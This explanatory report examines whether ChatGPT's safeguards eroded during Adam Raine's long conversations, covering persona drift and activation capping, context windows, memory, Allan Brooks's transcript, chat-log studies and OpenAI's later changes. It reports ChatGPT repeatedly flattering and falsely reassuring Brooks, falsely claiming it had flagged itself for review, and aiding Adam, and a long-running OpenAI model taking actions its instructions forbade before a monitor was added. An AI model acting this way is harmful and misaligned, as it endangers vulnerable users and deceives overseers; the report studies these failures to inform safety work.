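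The user's latest message mattered more than the length of the conversation. Its content explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before, though a user's message also depends on the conversation so far. Emotional disclosures tended to move models away from the assistant end, while technical questions and practical requests kept them there. In one conversation where Qwen was playing a criminal, a series of ordinary practical questions brought it back to its normal range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated trials.

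This suggests that ChatGPT's replies to Adam would vary with the subject rather than steadily worsen. On March 27, it gave sound medical advice and harmful replies within hours of each other, which fits that pattern. Persona drift may well explain the replies that presented ChatGPT as his closest confidant. In the study, Qwen gave a similar reply to a simulated user who was withdrawing from everyone: "I will be with you forever". Persona drift explains ChatGPT's technical answers less well, because technical questions tended to keep the models in their assistant character.

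Drift also makes harmful replies possible but not certain. In another test, the researchers gave models a role in the first turn and asked a harmful question in the second. The correlation between a model's position on the axis and its rate of harmful replies was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Models playing an angel and models playing a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but those playing the demon gave more harmful replies. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies.

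The researchers' remedy, activation capping, prevents a model from moving too far. At selected layers, software replaces the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to a length of one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's current position on it, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. The software changes nothing if the model is above that limit, but if the model is 8 units below, it adds 8 units in the direction of the assistant.

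Capping reduced harmful replies to the dangerous role prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering the models' overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These results are probably a little optimistic, because Lu and colleagues tried many settings and chose the best ones using the same tests. They also replayed several conversations with the user's messages unchanged. In one, Llama had originally endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it suggested that the user seek out other people, and later treated the same message as a sign of serious distress. This is closer to Adam's situation than the role prompts are, but it is a single example, and the researchers do not claim that the new reply was the best one.

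None of the three models was among the most advanced available, and the users were simulated. Capping requires access to a model's activations, so only OpenAI could test whether it would have helped GPT-4o.

Later studies support parts of this account and complicate others. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested much longer conversations, putting the same 25 questions to models at 12 points in real coding sessions, one of which had 1,242 turns. Drift was common among the 23 models, but its average size ranged from slightly below zero to 0.83 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Because the questions stayed the same, the drift cannot be due to harder questions. Coding had caused little drift over 15 turns in the earlier study, so very long sessions may have an effect that short simulations miss.

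*Social Priors* (2026) raises doubts about how much of a model's behavior the axis controls. It adapted Qwen 3 32B in four ways to study trust and cooperation, and all four versions moved away from the assistant end. Capping that movement did not change the behavior being studied, so a model can evidently drift along the axis while its behavior changes for another reason. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction only as a measuring scale and does not treat it as the one true assistant direction. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that the direction varies by language and matches the English one least in languages with little training text.

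The link to emotional attachment also needs more testing. *CoMPASS* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI model plays a vulnerable user who tries to form a one-sided bond with a chatbot. Its conversations lasted at most 12 turns, and most ended sooner.

### How much of Adam's conversations fit in the context window

Earlier concessions, diluted attention and persona drift all work through the text in a model's input, which could hold only a small part of what Adam and ChatGPT wrote. Adam subscribed to ChatGPT Plus, for which a version of OpenAI's *Pricing* page from before GPT-4o's release lists a context window of 32,000 tokens. Subscribers were still complaining about that limit in 2025, in forum threads such as *We need bigger context windows in ChatGPT* (2025) and *Chat GPT Plus Context window*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* page for outside developers lists 128,000 tokens for the same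 model, so the lower limit came from the subscription, not the model.

The estimates below allow 2,000 tokens for standing instructions and saved notes, and an average of 20 words for each of Adam's messages, which is roughly typical of those in the complaint. ChatGPT's average reply is harder to guess. The one reply whose full length Tuquero reported had 384 words, but many were probably shorter. The last column uses the rate of 54 messages an hour implied by the family's figures for March.

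| Average length of ChatGPT's replies | Turns that fit in the window | Time to fill it |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 words | about 190 | 3.5 hours |
| 200 words | about 100 | 1.9 hours |
| 384 words | about 55 | 1 hour |

At 200 messages a day, Adam would have sent about 6,200 in March, and the window could hold 1 to 3 percent of them. On the busiest days, when he and ChatGPT allegedly exchanged more than 650 messages, the conversation would have filled the window two to six times over. Photographs would have taken up more space.

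The context window limits any weakening caused by the amount of text alone, because attention cannot become more diluted once the window is full. A full window in April held no more text than a full window in January. If ChatGPT's safeguards were weaker in April, the extra months of text cannot be the direct cause.

Within a single continuing chat, an early message could indirectly affect replies long after it had dropped out of the context window. An intimate message might lead to an intimate reply, which encourages another, and the later replies would keep the same tone going after the first message was gone. But a warning sign that Adam mentioned only once would be lost unless someone mentioned it again.

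The context window for Plus subscribers has since grown. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026) lists 54,000 tokens for fast models and 256,000 for reasoning models as of September 2026. A larger window keeps earlier signs of danger available for longer, but it can also keep more of the model's earlier bad replies.

### What carried over between conversations

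ChatGPT's saved memory could carry details between chats months apart. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself, and these memories remained even after users deleted the original chat. In September 2024, the month Adam became a regular user, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be better at "updating memory with key parts of a conversation", according to its release notes.

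The company also said it was steering ChatGPT away from saving sensitive information, such as health details, unless a user explicitly asked. This privacy rule was sensible, but it could have kept Raine's suicide attempts, which should have made ChatGPT careful, out of the notes while letting in the tastes and beliefs that helped it sound like an old friend. Edelson PC alleges that the notes did include some worrying facts and amounted to a "comprehensive psychiatric profile", but they are not public. OpenAI has acknowledged that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

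On April 10, 2025, the day before Adam died, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would also draw on users' past conversations, starting with Plus and Pro subscribers. If the feature was already active on his account, the last replies he received may have reflected more of his history than any earlier ones. The feature could have supplied the August date that ChatGPT mentioned that night, but so could a saved note or a recent message. For nearly all of the preceding months, a new chat would have started with no record of his past except the saved notes.

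The proposed causes therefore make different predictions about new chats and about change over several months.

| Possible cause | Effect of opening a new chat | Could it grow over several months? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier concessions | Removes them | Only within a continuing chat |
| Diluted attention | Restores the original balance | No, it stops growing when the window is full |
| Short training examples | Returns the model to familiar conditions | Not through length alone, once the window is full |
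| Training on approval | None | Only if OpenAI changes the model |
| Persona drift | Resets it until the user's messages cause it again | Yes, if those messages become more emotional |
| Saved memory | Carries the notes over | Yes, as notes accumulate |
| Change in the user | None | Yes |

Change in the user may matter more than any of the others, because it can make the same style of reply more dangerous. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested the companion chatbot Replika with simulated users. About 66 percent of Replika's harmful replies came after a user said they intended to do something risky. When Replika supported or mirrored the user in response to such messages, 72 percent of its replies were harmful. Harmful replies were much rarer after neutral messages.

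Users can also weaken a chatbot's safeguards without meaning to. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) found large differences among 17 chatbots in how long they kept recommending help to users who turned it down. If Adam often dismissed ChatGPT's referrals, that could explain why they became rarer, as his father says they did.

However, his decline may have been partly due to ChatGPT. If its replies deepened his isolation, they also contributed to the more desperate messages that later drew worse replies. This feedback could continue across chats even if the safeguards were at full strength at the start of each one, because Adam would remember the earlier conversations.

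OpenAI could separate some of these effects by running Adam's April messages through that spring's versions of GPT-4o under three conditions: with no account history, with only his saved notes, and with both the notes and the chat that preceded each message. If the replies got worse when the notes were added, that would suggest memory contributed. A further decline when the preceding chat was added would suggest the safeguards weakened within the conversation.

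## Other users' long conversations and long-running AI systems

Adam Raine's full logs are not public, but some other ChatGPT users have released theirs. The best documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto. In May 2025, he became convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He recovered after three weeks and gave the transcript to reporters. Brooks was drawn into a delusion and was not suicidal for most of that time, so his transcript is mainly evidence about a different safeguard. But his lawyers say he used GPT-4o, the same model Adam used.

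### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

The New York Times analyzed Brooks's transcript in an article that also appeared in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT over 21 days, in more than 5,000 exchanges. This was about 240 a day, slightly more than the 200 messages a day that Adam's family reports for March. Brooks wrote 90,000 words, and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. He later sued OpenAI, and his *Amended Complaint* mentions several conversations, so he probably used more than one chat over the three weeks.

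| When | What Brooks wrote | How ChatGPT replied |
|---|---|---|
| May 6, afternoon | Asked for a simple explanation of pi | Gave an accurate one |
| Later that day | Called current mathematics a "2D approach to a 4D world" | Called this "incredibly insightful" |
| Midnight, eight hours after the first question | Asked whether he sounded delusional | "Not even remotely crazy" |
| May 13 | Asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop | Said that it was not, and that his work was real |
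| May 19 | Said his brother thought he was having a mania | Told him he was neither manic nor delusional |
| Late May | Confronted it with a second chatbot's opinion | Defended the work, then admitted it was not real |
| After that | Said his mental health was "2000x worse" | Suggested professional help and gave a suicide hotline |

Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. It was already giving false reassurance on the first night, whereas a gradual decline over the three weeks would have produced some honest answers near the start.

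Erosion could still have happened within that first day. At his average pace, Brooks would have had about 130 exchanges with ChatGPT by midnight. With replies of about 200 words, those exchanges would more than fill a paid account's context window, so length alone could have had its full effect by then. But Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, saw the tone change earlier, when ChatGPT praised Brooks's remark about a 4D world. That change looks more like sycophancy, set off when Brooks moved from asking about established facts to offering his own ideas. Toner also told the Times that longer interactions are more likely to "go off the rails".

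The reporters also gave excerpts from the transcript to two other models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked each to write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, no matter where in the conversation they started. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, they confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat. Each excerpt had fewer than 20 messages, so a model did not need weeks of conversation to go along with him.

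When Brooks himself described the discovery to Gemini in a new chat, Gemini called the chance that the claims were true "extremely low (approaching 0%)". A short stretch of earlier agreement may therefore make a large difference. But the comparison is loose, because Brooks asked Gemini to judge the whole story, while many of the messages in the excerpts contained no request for a judgment.

Brooks's state of mind may also have changed. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages for the Times saw "signs of a manic episode with psychotic features" and noted that he was using cannabis. Brooks disputes that cannabis played a part, and his therapist did not consider him psychotic.

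Brooks asked about pi more than a week after OpenAI began withdrawing its overly agreeable GPT-4o update, so that update cannot explain the flattery. If OpenAI had made no further change by then, Brooks was talking to the same version that Adam used in the last two weeks of his life.

### What the safety classifiers measured

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the transcript from Brooks and ran safety classifiers on part of it. OpenAI had developed the classifiers for its research with MIT, published as *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). Futurism reported that more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90 percent affirmed his uniqueness. The percentages come from a sample of 200 messages, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s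 delusional spirals*, a repost of a TechCrunch article.

These figures show how common the behavior was, but not whether it increased. Even if Adler chose the 200 messages at random, he could not have reliably detected a change smaller than about 10 percentage points between the first half and the second. A rate that averages 85 percent also has little room to rise.

The results are better evidence about detection. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". There is no public evidence that OpenAI ran them on Brooks's messages at the time. A New York Times investigation, excerpted in the blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), reported that the company's investigators were then looking for fraud,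 foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. If so, OpenAI may have had nobody assigned to review high self-harm scores on an account like Adam's.

When Brooks realized what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report itself. It told him that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and that people would review the conversation, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks then wrote to the company's support staff, who first sent advice on personalization settings. These failures had little to do with the length of his conversations, but they left him without the human help that might have made up for the model's mistakes.

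### Late and missing crisis responses

The California courts joined Brooks's lawsuit, among others, with the Raines' case. He alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him when it should have told him to rest or seek help. When he wrote that he was obsessed from waking until he fell asleep, ChatGPT called this obsession "in its purest and most sacred form". His lawyers blame the product's design, including its agreeableness and memory. They allege that updates changed the product between 2023 and May 2025, which is a different claim from saying that it got worse during a conversation.

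Another suit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT answered 1,460 messages from one manic user within 48 hours, according to Wong in *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*. That is about one message every two minutes. OpenAI could have suspected a problem from the message count alone, because it indicated that the user was hardly sleeping. The allegation concerns the failure to interrupt the conversation, and it would be just as serious if every reply had been as safe as the first.

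In at least one case, ChatGPT's response improved late in the conversation. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, he told the chatbot he was planning violence. Nolan, citing Rolling Stone, writes that its first replies appeared to encourage his anger, but its safety filters eventually activated and it urged him to seek help. Taylor died later that day. OpenAI was rolling out the overly agreeable update that week, which may have affected the early replies.

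Similarly, at the end of Brooks's transcript, after more than a million words, ChatGPT still gave him a hotline number once he said plainly that his mental health had collapsed. In both cases, the crisis response seems to have depended on how explicit the user was, and a long history did not prevent it. On Adam's last night, however, ChatGPT wrote that it understood what he was asking and still helped him.

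### Studies of many chat logs

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, one of whom died by suicide. Four fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o. The Stanford-led team defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They then used a language model to score how well each definition fit each message, given the three messages before it. The model's classifications agreed moderately well with those of human raters.

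Two of the researchers also checked every message that the model had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69 of them. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4 percent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. They did worse with the 82 messages about violence toward others, discouraging it in only 16.7 percent of cases.

The safeguards were clearly unreliable for these users, but 69 messages are too few to show whether the safeguards weakened as conversations went on. If half the messages came early in a conversation and half came late, the rates of good replies in the two halves would have to differ by more than 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Even a very large collection of logs may contain few of the messages that matter most.

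Moore and colleagues did find a link between conversation length and other kinds of message. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages, and over 50 percent longer after the chatbot presented itself as sentient. The researchers suggest that safeguards on these subjects may weaken over many turns. But they measured how much conversation followed a message, not whether such messages became more common as the conversation grew. Romantic interest could itself make conversations longer, since someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot has a reason to keep talking to it.

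A person's total use could also be very long even if most of their chats were short. The 19 users had 4,761 conversations, half of which had 14 messages or fewer. Those short conversations contain less than 9 percent of all the messages, so most of the text came from much longer ones. One user pasted the same ritual message into many new chats to bring back the chatbot's adopted personality, so starting a new chat does little to protect against anything the user deliberately carries over.

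In a related study, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, asked how far each side's delusional messages predicted the next ones. They also used logs from 19 people, with about 390,000 messages. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect shrinks with every turn. For the chatbot's next reply, the model adds up the effects of earlier messages like this:

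log-odds of a delusional reply = *a* + *b* × (recent delusional replies) + *c* × (recent delusional user messages)

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Here *a* is the starting level, *b* and *c* are the strengths of the two influences, and older messages count for less in both sums. A user's delusional message immediately and strongly affected the chatbot, but this effect halved in less than half a turn. The effect of the chatbot's own replies took about 2.5 turns to halve, so it could build up.

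The study estimates that, on average, the chatbot's next reply has about a 7 percent chance of endorsing a delusion if neither side has recently endorsed one. The chance rises to 17 percent after one delusional reply and to 77 percent after ten in a row, even if the user's messages are sensible. Ten sound replies would then lower it to 9 percent.

Mehta and colleagues measured how much the chatbot and the user each influenced themselves and each other. Over the conversations as a whole, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of these four effects. This supports the idea that earlier concessions lead to more concessions. But the effect depends on what the chatbot has said recently, not on how long the conversation has lasted. On this account, a long conversation is dangerous mainly because it offers more chances to start a run of bad replies, and a chatbot that recovered quickly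 could stay safe for thousands of turns.

The researchers could not experiment on people in the middle of a delusion, so they could show only that one kind of message regularly came before another. Something else, such as a change in the user's mood, could have influenced both. Their study was about delusions, and nobody has published the same analysis for replies about self-harm.

### How typical these users are

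Nearly all of these records exist because something went badly wrong. Many participants in the Stanford-led study came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. The Times noticed Brooks because he had posted about his experience on Reddit. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reports that OpenAI estimates 0.07 percent of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The 19 volunteers in the Stanford-led study are unlikely to represent even that group.

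The way logs are selected can also make safeguards appear to weaken when they have not. People tend to stop using a chatbot, or start saving evidence, soon after the worst moment, so their logs will often end with a crisis even if every reply carried the same risk. A fair test would also need long conversations that ended well, but people have little reason to donate those to a study of harm.

Anthropic avoided much of this problem by sampling its own users' conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated how likely the rest were to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The researchers used summaries of groups of similar conversations to protect users' privacy.

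About 1,100 conversations, or 0.076 percent of the sample, had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The researchers calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind. Users showed signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations.

Sharma and colleagues examined groups of conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort reality and found that most of them escalated. In one group, Claude confirmed users' increasingly elaborate claims of persecution over some 30 to 50 exchanges or more. These findings are the best evidence that the pattern in Brooks's transcript also occurs among users who never complained to anyone. They are weaker evidence that safeguards eroded, because the users usually asked for confirmation and built on each answer, so Claude was responding to more extreme claims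 later on.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A company that relies on user complaints to find problems will therefore miss many of the people who most need help, at least until they change their minds, as Brooks did.

Company data also have a selection problem. Adler warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that "reflect positively upon the company", according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies give independent researchers anonymized records of harmful conversations and of worrying ones that led to no reported harm. The latter would provide some of the comparison cases missing from lawsuits and donated logs.

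### A model built to work for long periods

Long use also creates problems when the user is not in distress or is hardly present. In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work on a difficult task by itself for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model sometimes took actions that its instructions or technical restrictions did not allow. Earlier models usually stopped at an obstacle and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the behavior, and the company paused access.

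OpenAI says that a model that works for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted, which resembles exposure. The company also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which is closer to erosion. When it trained the model to remember instructions better, the model followed them for longer. OpenAI published no failure rates for runs of different lengths, so the relative importance of the two effects is unknown.

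OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests and argued that tests should run as long as real use does. It also added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of steps and can pause its work, because steps that each look harmless can together lead to an unacceptable result. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

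The Raine case is clearly similar in two ways. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic describe for conversations about self-harm are probably much shorter than Adam's heaviest use, and the classifiers that allegedly scored his messages one at a time could miss a danger that built up across many of them. In 2026, OpenAI found the equivalent problems during a limited trial among its own employees and could stop the trial, whereas ChatGPT was already a public product when Adam used it.

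The causes are probably different, though. The long-running model was completing a task, not talking to a distressed person, so sympathy, flattery and persona drift are unlikely explanations. The instructions it lost track of were in the text it was working from, whereas ChatGPT's refusal to help with self-harm came mainly from training. The newer model also kept going when it should have stopped, which is nearly the opposite of ChatGPT giving way to Adam.

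## What OpenAI and lawmakers changed, and how well it works

Between September 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to suicidal users, gave ChatGPT short notes on earlier signs of danger, created ways to alert parents and friends, and withdrew GPT-4o. Most of these changes would help whether the old safeguards weakened over long conversations or were unreliable from the start, so their success would not show which happened in Adam's case. Most of the favorable results come from OpenAI, and outside tests are less favorable.

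| Launched or announced | Change | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Routing of sensitive messages to other models | Users whose chats turn to sensitive or emotional subjects |
| September 29, 2025 | Parental controls and alerts | Teenagers who share a linked account with a parent |
| October 3, 2025 | Retrained GPT-5 | Users of the default model |
| January 20, 2026 | Age prediction | Users of consumer plans, with the European Union following later |
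| February 13, 2026 | Withdrawal of GPT-4o | ChatGPT users, but not outside developers |
| May 7, 2026 | Trusted Contact | Adults who nominate someone |
| May 14, 2026 | Safety summaries | Users in rare, high-risk situations |
| August 18, 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Users who say they are 13 to 17, or whom the software judges to be under 18 |

### The retrained model

OpenAI tested the October model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Automated graders rated it 91 percent compliant with OpenAI's detailed guides to good and bad replies, compared with 77 percent for the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI also trained the model with these guides, so the result mainly measures how well the model learned the company's own standard.

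Clinicians provided a more independent check, although OpenAI recruited them. They found that the new model gave 52 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, the model Adam used, in hard conversations about self-harm and suicide. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so whether some of the remaining answers are failures is probably a matter of opinion.

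The clinicians and the automated graders differ more on emotional reliance, the problem closest to the replies that drew Adam away from his family. By the automated graders' count, the August model failed 50 percent of the time and the October model 3 percent. Clinicians found that the October model gave only 42 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. If both had applied the same standard to the same conversations, these figures would mean that the August GPT-5 failed almost ten times as often as GPT-4o, which is hard to believe. More likely, the automated test was easier for a model trained on OpenAI's guides.

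Progress was also slower on the most dangerous kind of reply. In OpenAI's standard test of requests for self-harm instructions, the share of acceptable replies rose from 80.5 to 89 percent. The test is deliberately hard, so ordinary users would see fewer failures, but a model that fails on one request in nine still needs other safeguards.

OpenAI built a separate test for long conversations, using realistic scenarios that it expected to cause failures, and estimated that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable. It didn't say how long the conversations were, or whether the figure applied to each reply or to a whole conversation. If it applied to each reply and failures were independent, a model that was 95 percent reliable would be more likely than not to give at least one bad reply in 14.

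In the caption to a chart of these results, OpenAI says that when users ask for self-harm instructions, the October model's safety "holds up better over long conversations". This implies that safety fell further with length in the comparison model, although the users in the test may also have become more insistent as the conversations went on. The chart is the closest OpenAI has come to publishing evidence for its August 2025 admission, and it suggests that training can reduce the problem.

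The October model is no longer available in ChatGPT, and its successors did not consistently improve on its results. *Beyond Simulations*, a January 2026 comparison of general models with Ash, a chatbot made for mental health support, reports that GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 12 percent of prompts about self-harm and suicide, GPT-5.1 to 44 percent and GPT-5.2 to 29 percent. Ash did so for 0.4 percent. These percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's scores because the prompts and the definition of harm differ. Comparisons between the three GPT models are more reliable because all three faced the same test. OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT as well.

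### Notes on earlier signs of danger

A better model can still miss a warning the user gave the day before. A user might say on Monday that he wants to die, then open a new chat on Tuesday and ask a factual question that would be harmless from anyone else. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are meant to connect the two chats.

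A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about the earlier danger. OpenAI stores this note separately from the ones ChatGPT uses to personalize its replies, and keeps it for a limited but unspecified time. ChatGPT can consult the note when a later conversation raises a serious safety concern. It is then meant to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much history to include and how long the model should consider it.

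OpenAI announced the summaries together with new training for single conversations, and reported gains for each. In suicide and self-harm cases, safe replies improved by 50 percent within long single conversations. Across several conversations, where the summaries apply, they improved by 39 percent with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. For threats to other people, the gains were 16 percent within long single conversations and 52 percent across several.

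OpenAI did not publish the scores behind these percentages, and a relative gain alone doesn't tell anyone how often the model still fails. The same 50 percent gain could leave very different failure rates:

| Safe replies before | Safe replies after a 50% gain | Failures that remain |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 30% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% | 90% | 10% |

The gains limit how high the earlier scores could have been, since no score can exceed 100 percent. A model that improved by half must have started at 67 percent or lower, so before the update it failed at least a third of the long self-harm conversations in the test. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.5 Instant failed at least 28 percent of the cases that spanned several conversations. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the earlier failure rates were at least 50 and 39 percent. The cases were deliberately difficult, but the failures came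 more than a year after Adam's death and after several rounds of safety training.

Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A few notes could still be badly mistaken despite these averages, and a mistake could carry over into other conversations. For example, if a note treated a novelist's plot as a confession, ChatGPT might respond cautiously to the novelist for some time. OpenAI found that in ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

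If Adam opened a new chat on March 21, a safety summary might have made his excuse about building a character much less believable. It would probably have helped less on April 11, when ChatGPT had already recognized his purpose.

The summaries are for acute danger, but people often reveal milder distress in pieces. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three community mental health support workers to test how AI assistants respond to such distress. They wrote nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, each with five clues that were concerning only when taken together. Every scenario used the same 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, once with all five clues in the user's last message and once with the clues scattered throughout. The support workers decided in advance what a good reply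 would be, from mentioning a source of help to setting the task aside and addressing the danger.

| Models | Good replies, clues together | Good replies, clues scattered |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

Both versions had the same number of turns, so length cannot explain the difference. The first four models mostly failed to connect the clues. A model could have this weakness from its first day, and it is separate from the weakening of safeguards over a long conversation. It is not inevitable, since the two Claude models did much better. The results don't contradict OpenAI's, because its update concentrated on suicide, self-harm and violence. But Adam's first months of conversation, when he wrote about numbness and loneliness, were closer to these scenarios than to an emergency.

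### Alerts to parents and friends

In August 2025, OpenAI had no human review for users who might harm themselves, but it now has human review for some of them. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced settings that let parents link their account to a teenager's. If the software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert. Parents can also set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off its memory, but they cannot read the conversations.

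OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the company extended the idea to adults. A user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects a serious danger of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a brief message that says self-harm came up and asks them to check in, without quoting the chat. OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour.

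These measures fill the largest gap in the protection Adam had, because his parents didn't know what was happening. They also work regardless of why the model's replies go wrong. Even if ChatGPT becomes less careful after hours of conversation, a person outside the conversation is unaffected by its length. But someone has to set up the link beforehand. Consumer Reports notes that the parental controls are optional and that parents need their own ChatGPT account. Adam's parents thought ChatGPT was a study aid and might have seen no reason to set them up.

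Age prediction removes part of that difficulty. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes software that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as account age, the times of day the user is active and their stated age. When the estimate is uncertain, the software applies the safer settings. Since August, users it classifies as minors have automatically received the version described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which adds break reminders and stricter rules about self-harm. OpenAI has also instructed the model not to use romantic language with teenagers or encourage them to depend on it. Alerts to parents still require a linked account.

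*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 chatbot models do better when told that the user is a teenager. Twelve clinicians helped design 106 scenarios, and another model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges. Half the test conditions included an instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and discourage dependence. The instruction cut failures on the clinicians' criteria from 43.3 to 24.9 percent overall, and failures involving emotional dependence from 54 to 15 percent.

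The instruction made no difference to some of the most serious failures. When a teenager hinted at suicide, the chatbots failed to respond properly 52 percent of the time with or without it, and the failure rate for self-harm stayed close to 75 percent. Making a chatbot less clingy is apparently easier than making it detect danger. Mock and colleagues tested the models through developer interfaces, not ChatGPT for Teens, which has additional training and software.

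They also compared different reactions by the teenager at the same point in the same conversation. Without the instruction, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a refusal, and they rose for more than 80 percent of the chatbots. When the teenager turned down outside help, failures involving emotional dependence rose for over 90 percent of the chatbots. The earlier conversation was identical, so its length can't account for these increases. When ChatGPT gave Adam sound first-aid advice, he told it to shut up, and it changed the subject.

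There are few outside tests of the parental controls, and most date from the first months. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers used a child's account and monitored the linked parent's inbox. Conversations about physical harm triggered more alerts than those on any other subject, but only some of the time. Conversations about fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations triggered none, which matters less here because OpenAI had promised alerts for acute distress. Ersoz and colleagues could not tell whether a missing alert was due to policy, a high threshold or an undelivered email.

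The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, also used a simulated teenager's account. Its *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls* raises concerns about delayed enforcement and how ChatGPT determines a user's age. Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT's protections had improved by late October 2025 but still rated ChatGPT "High Risk" and advised teenagers not to use it for mental health advice. None of these assessments covers the version for teenagers introduced in August 2026.

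### Rerouted messages and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI also reduced its reliance on GPT-4o. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it announced that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By late September it was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by the programmer Willison (2025) that routing happens message by message, that any switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask.

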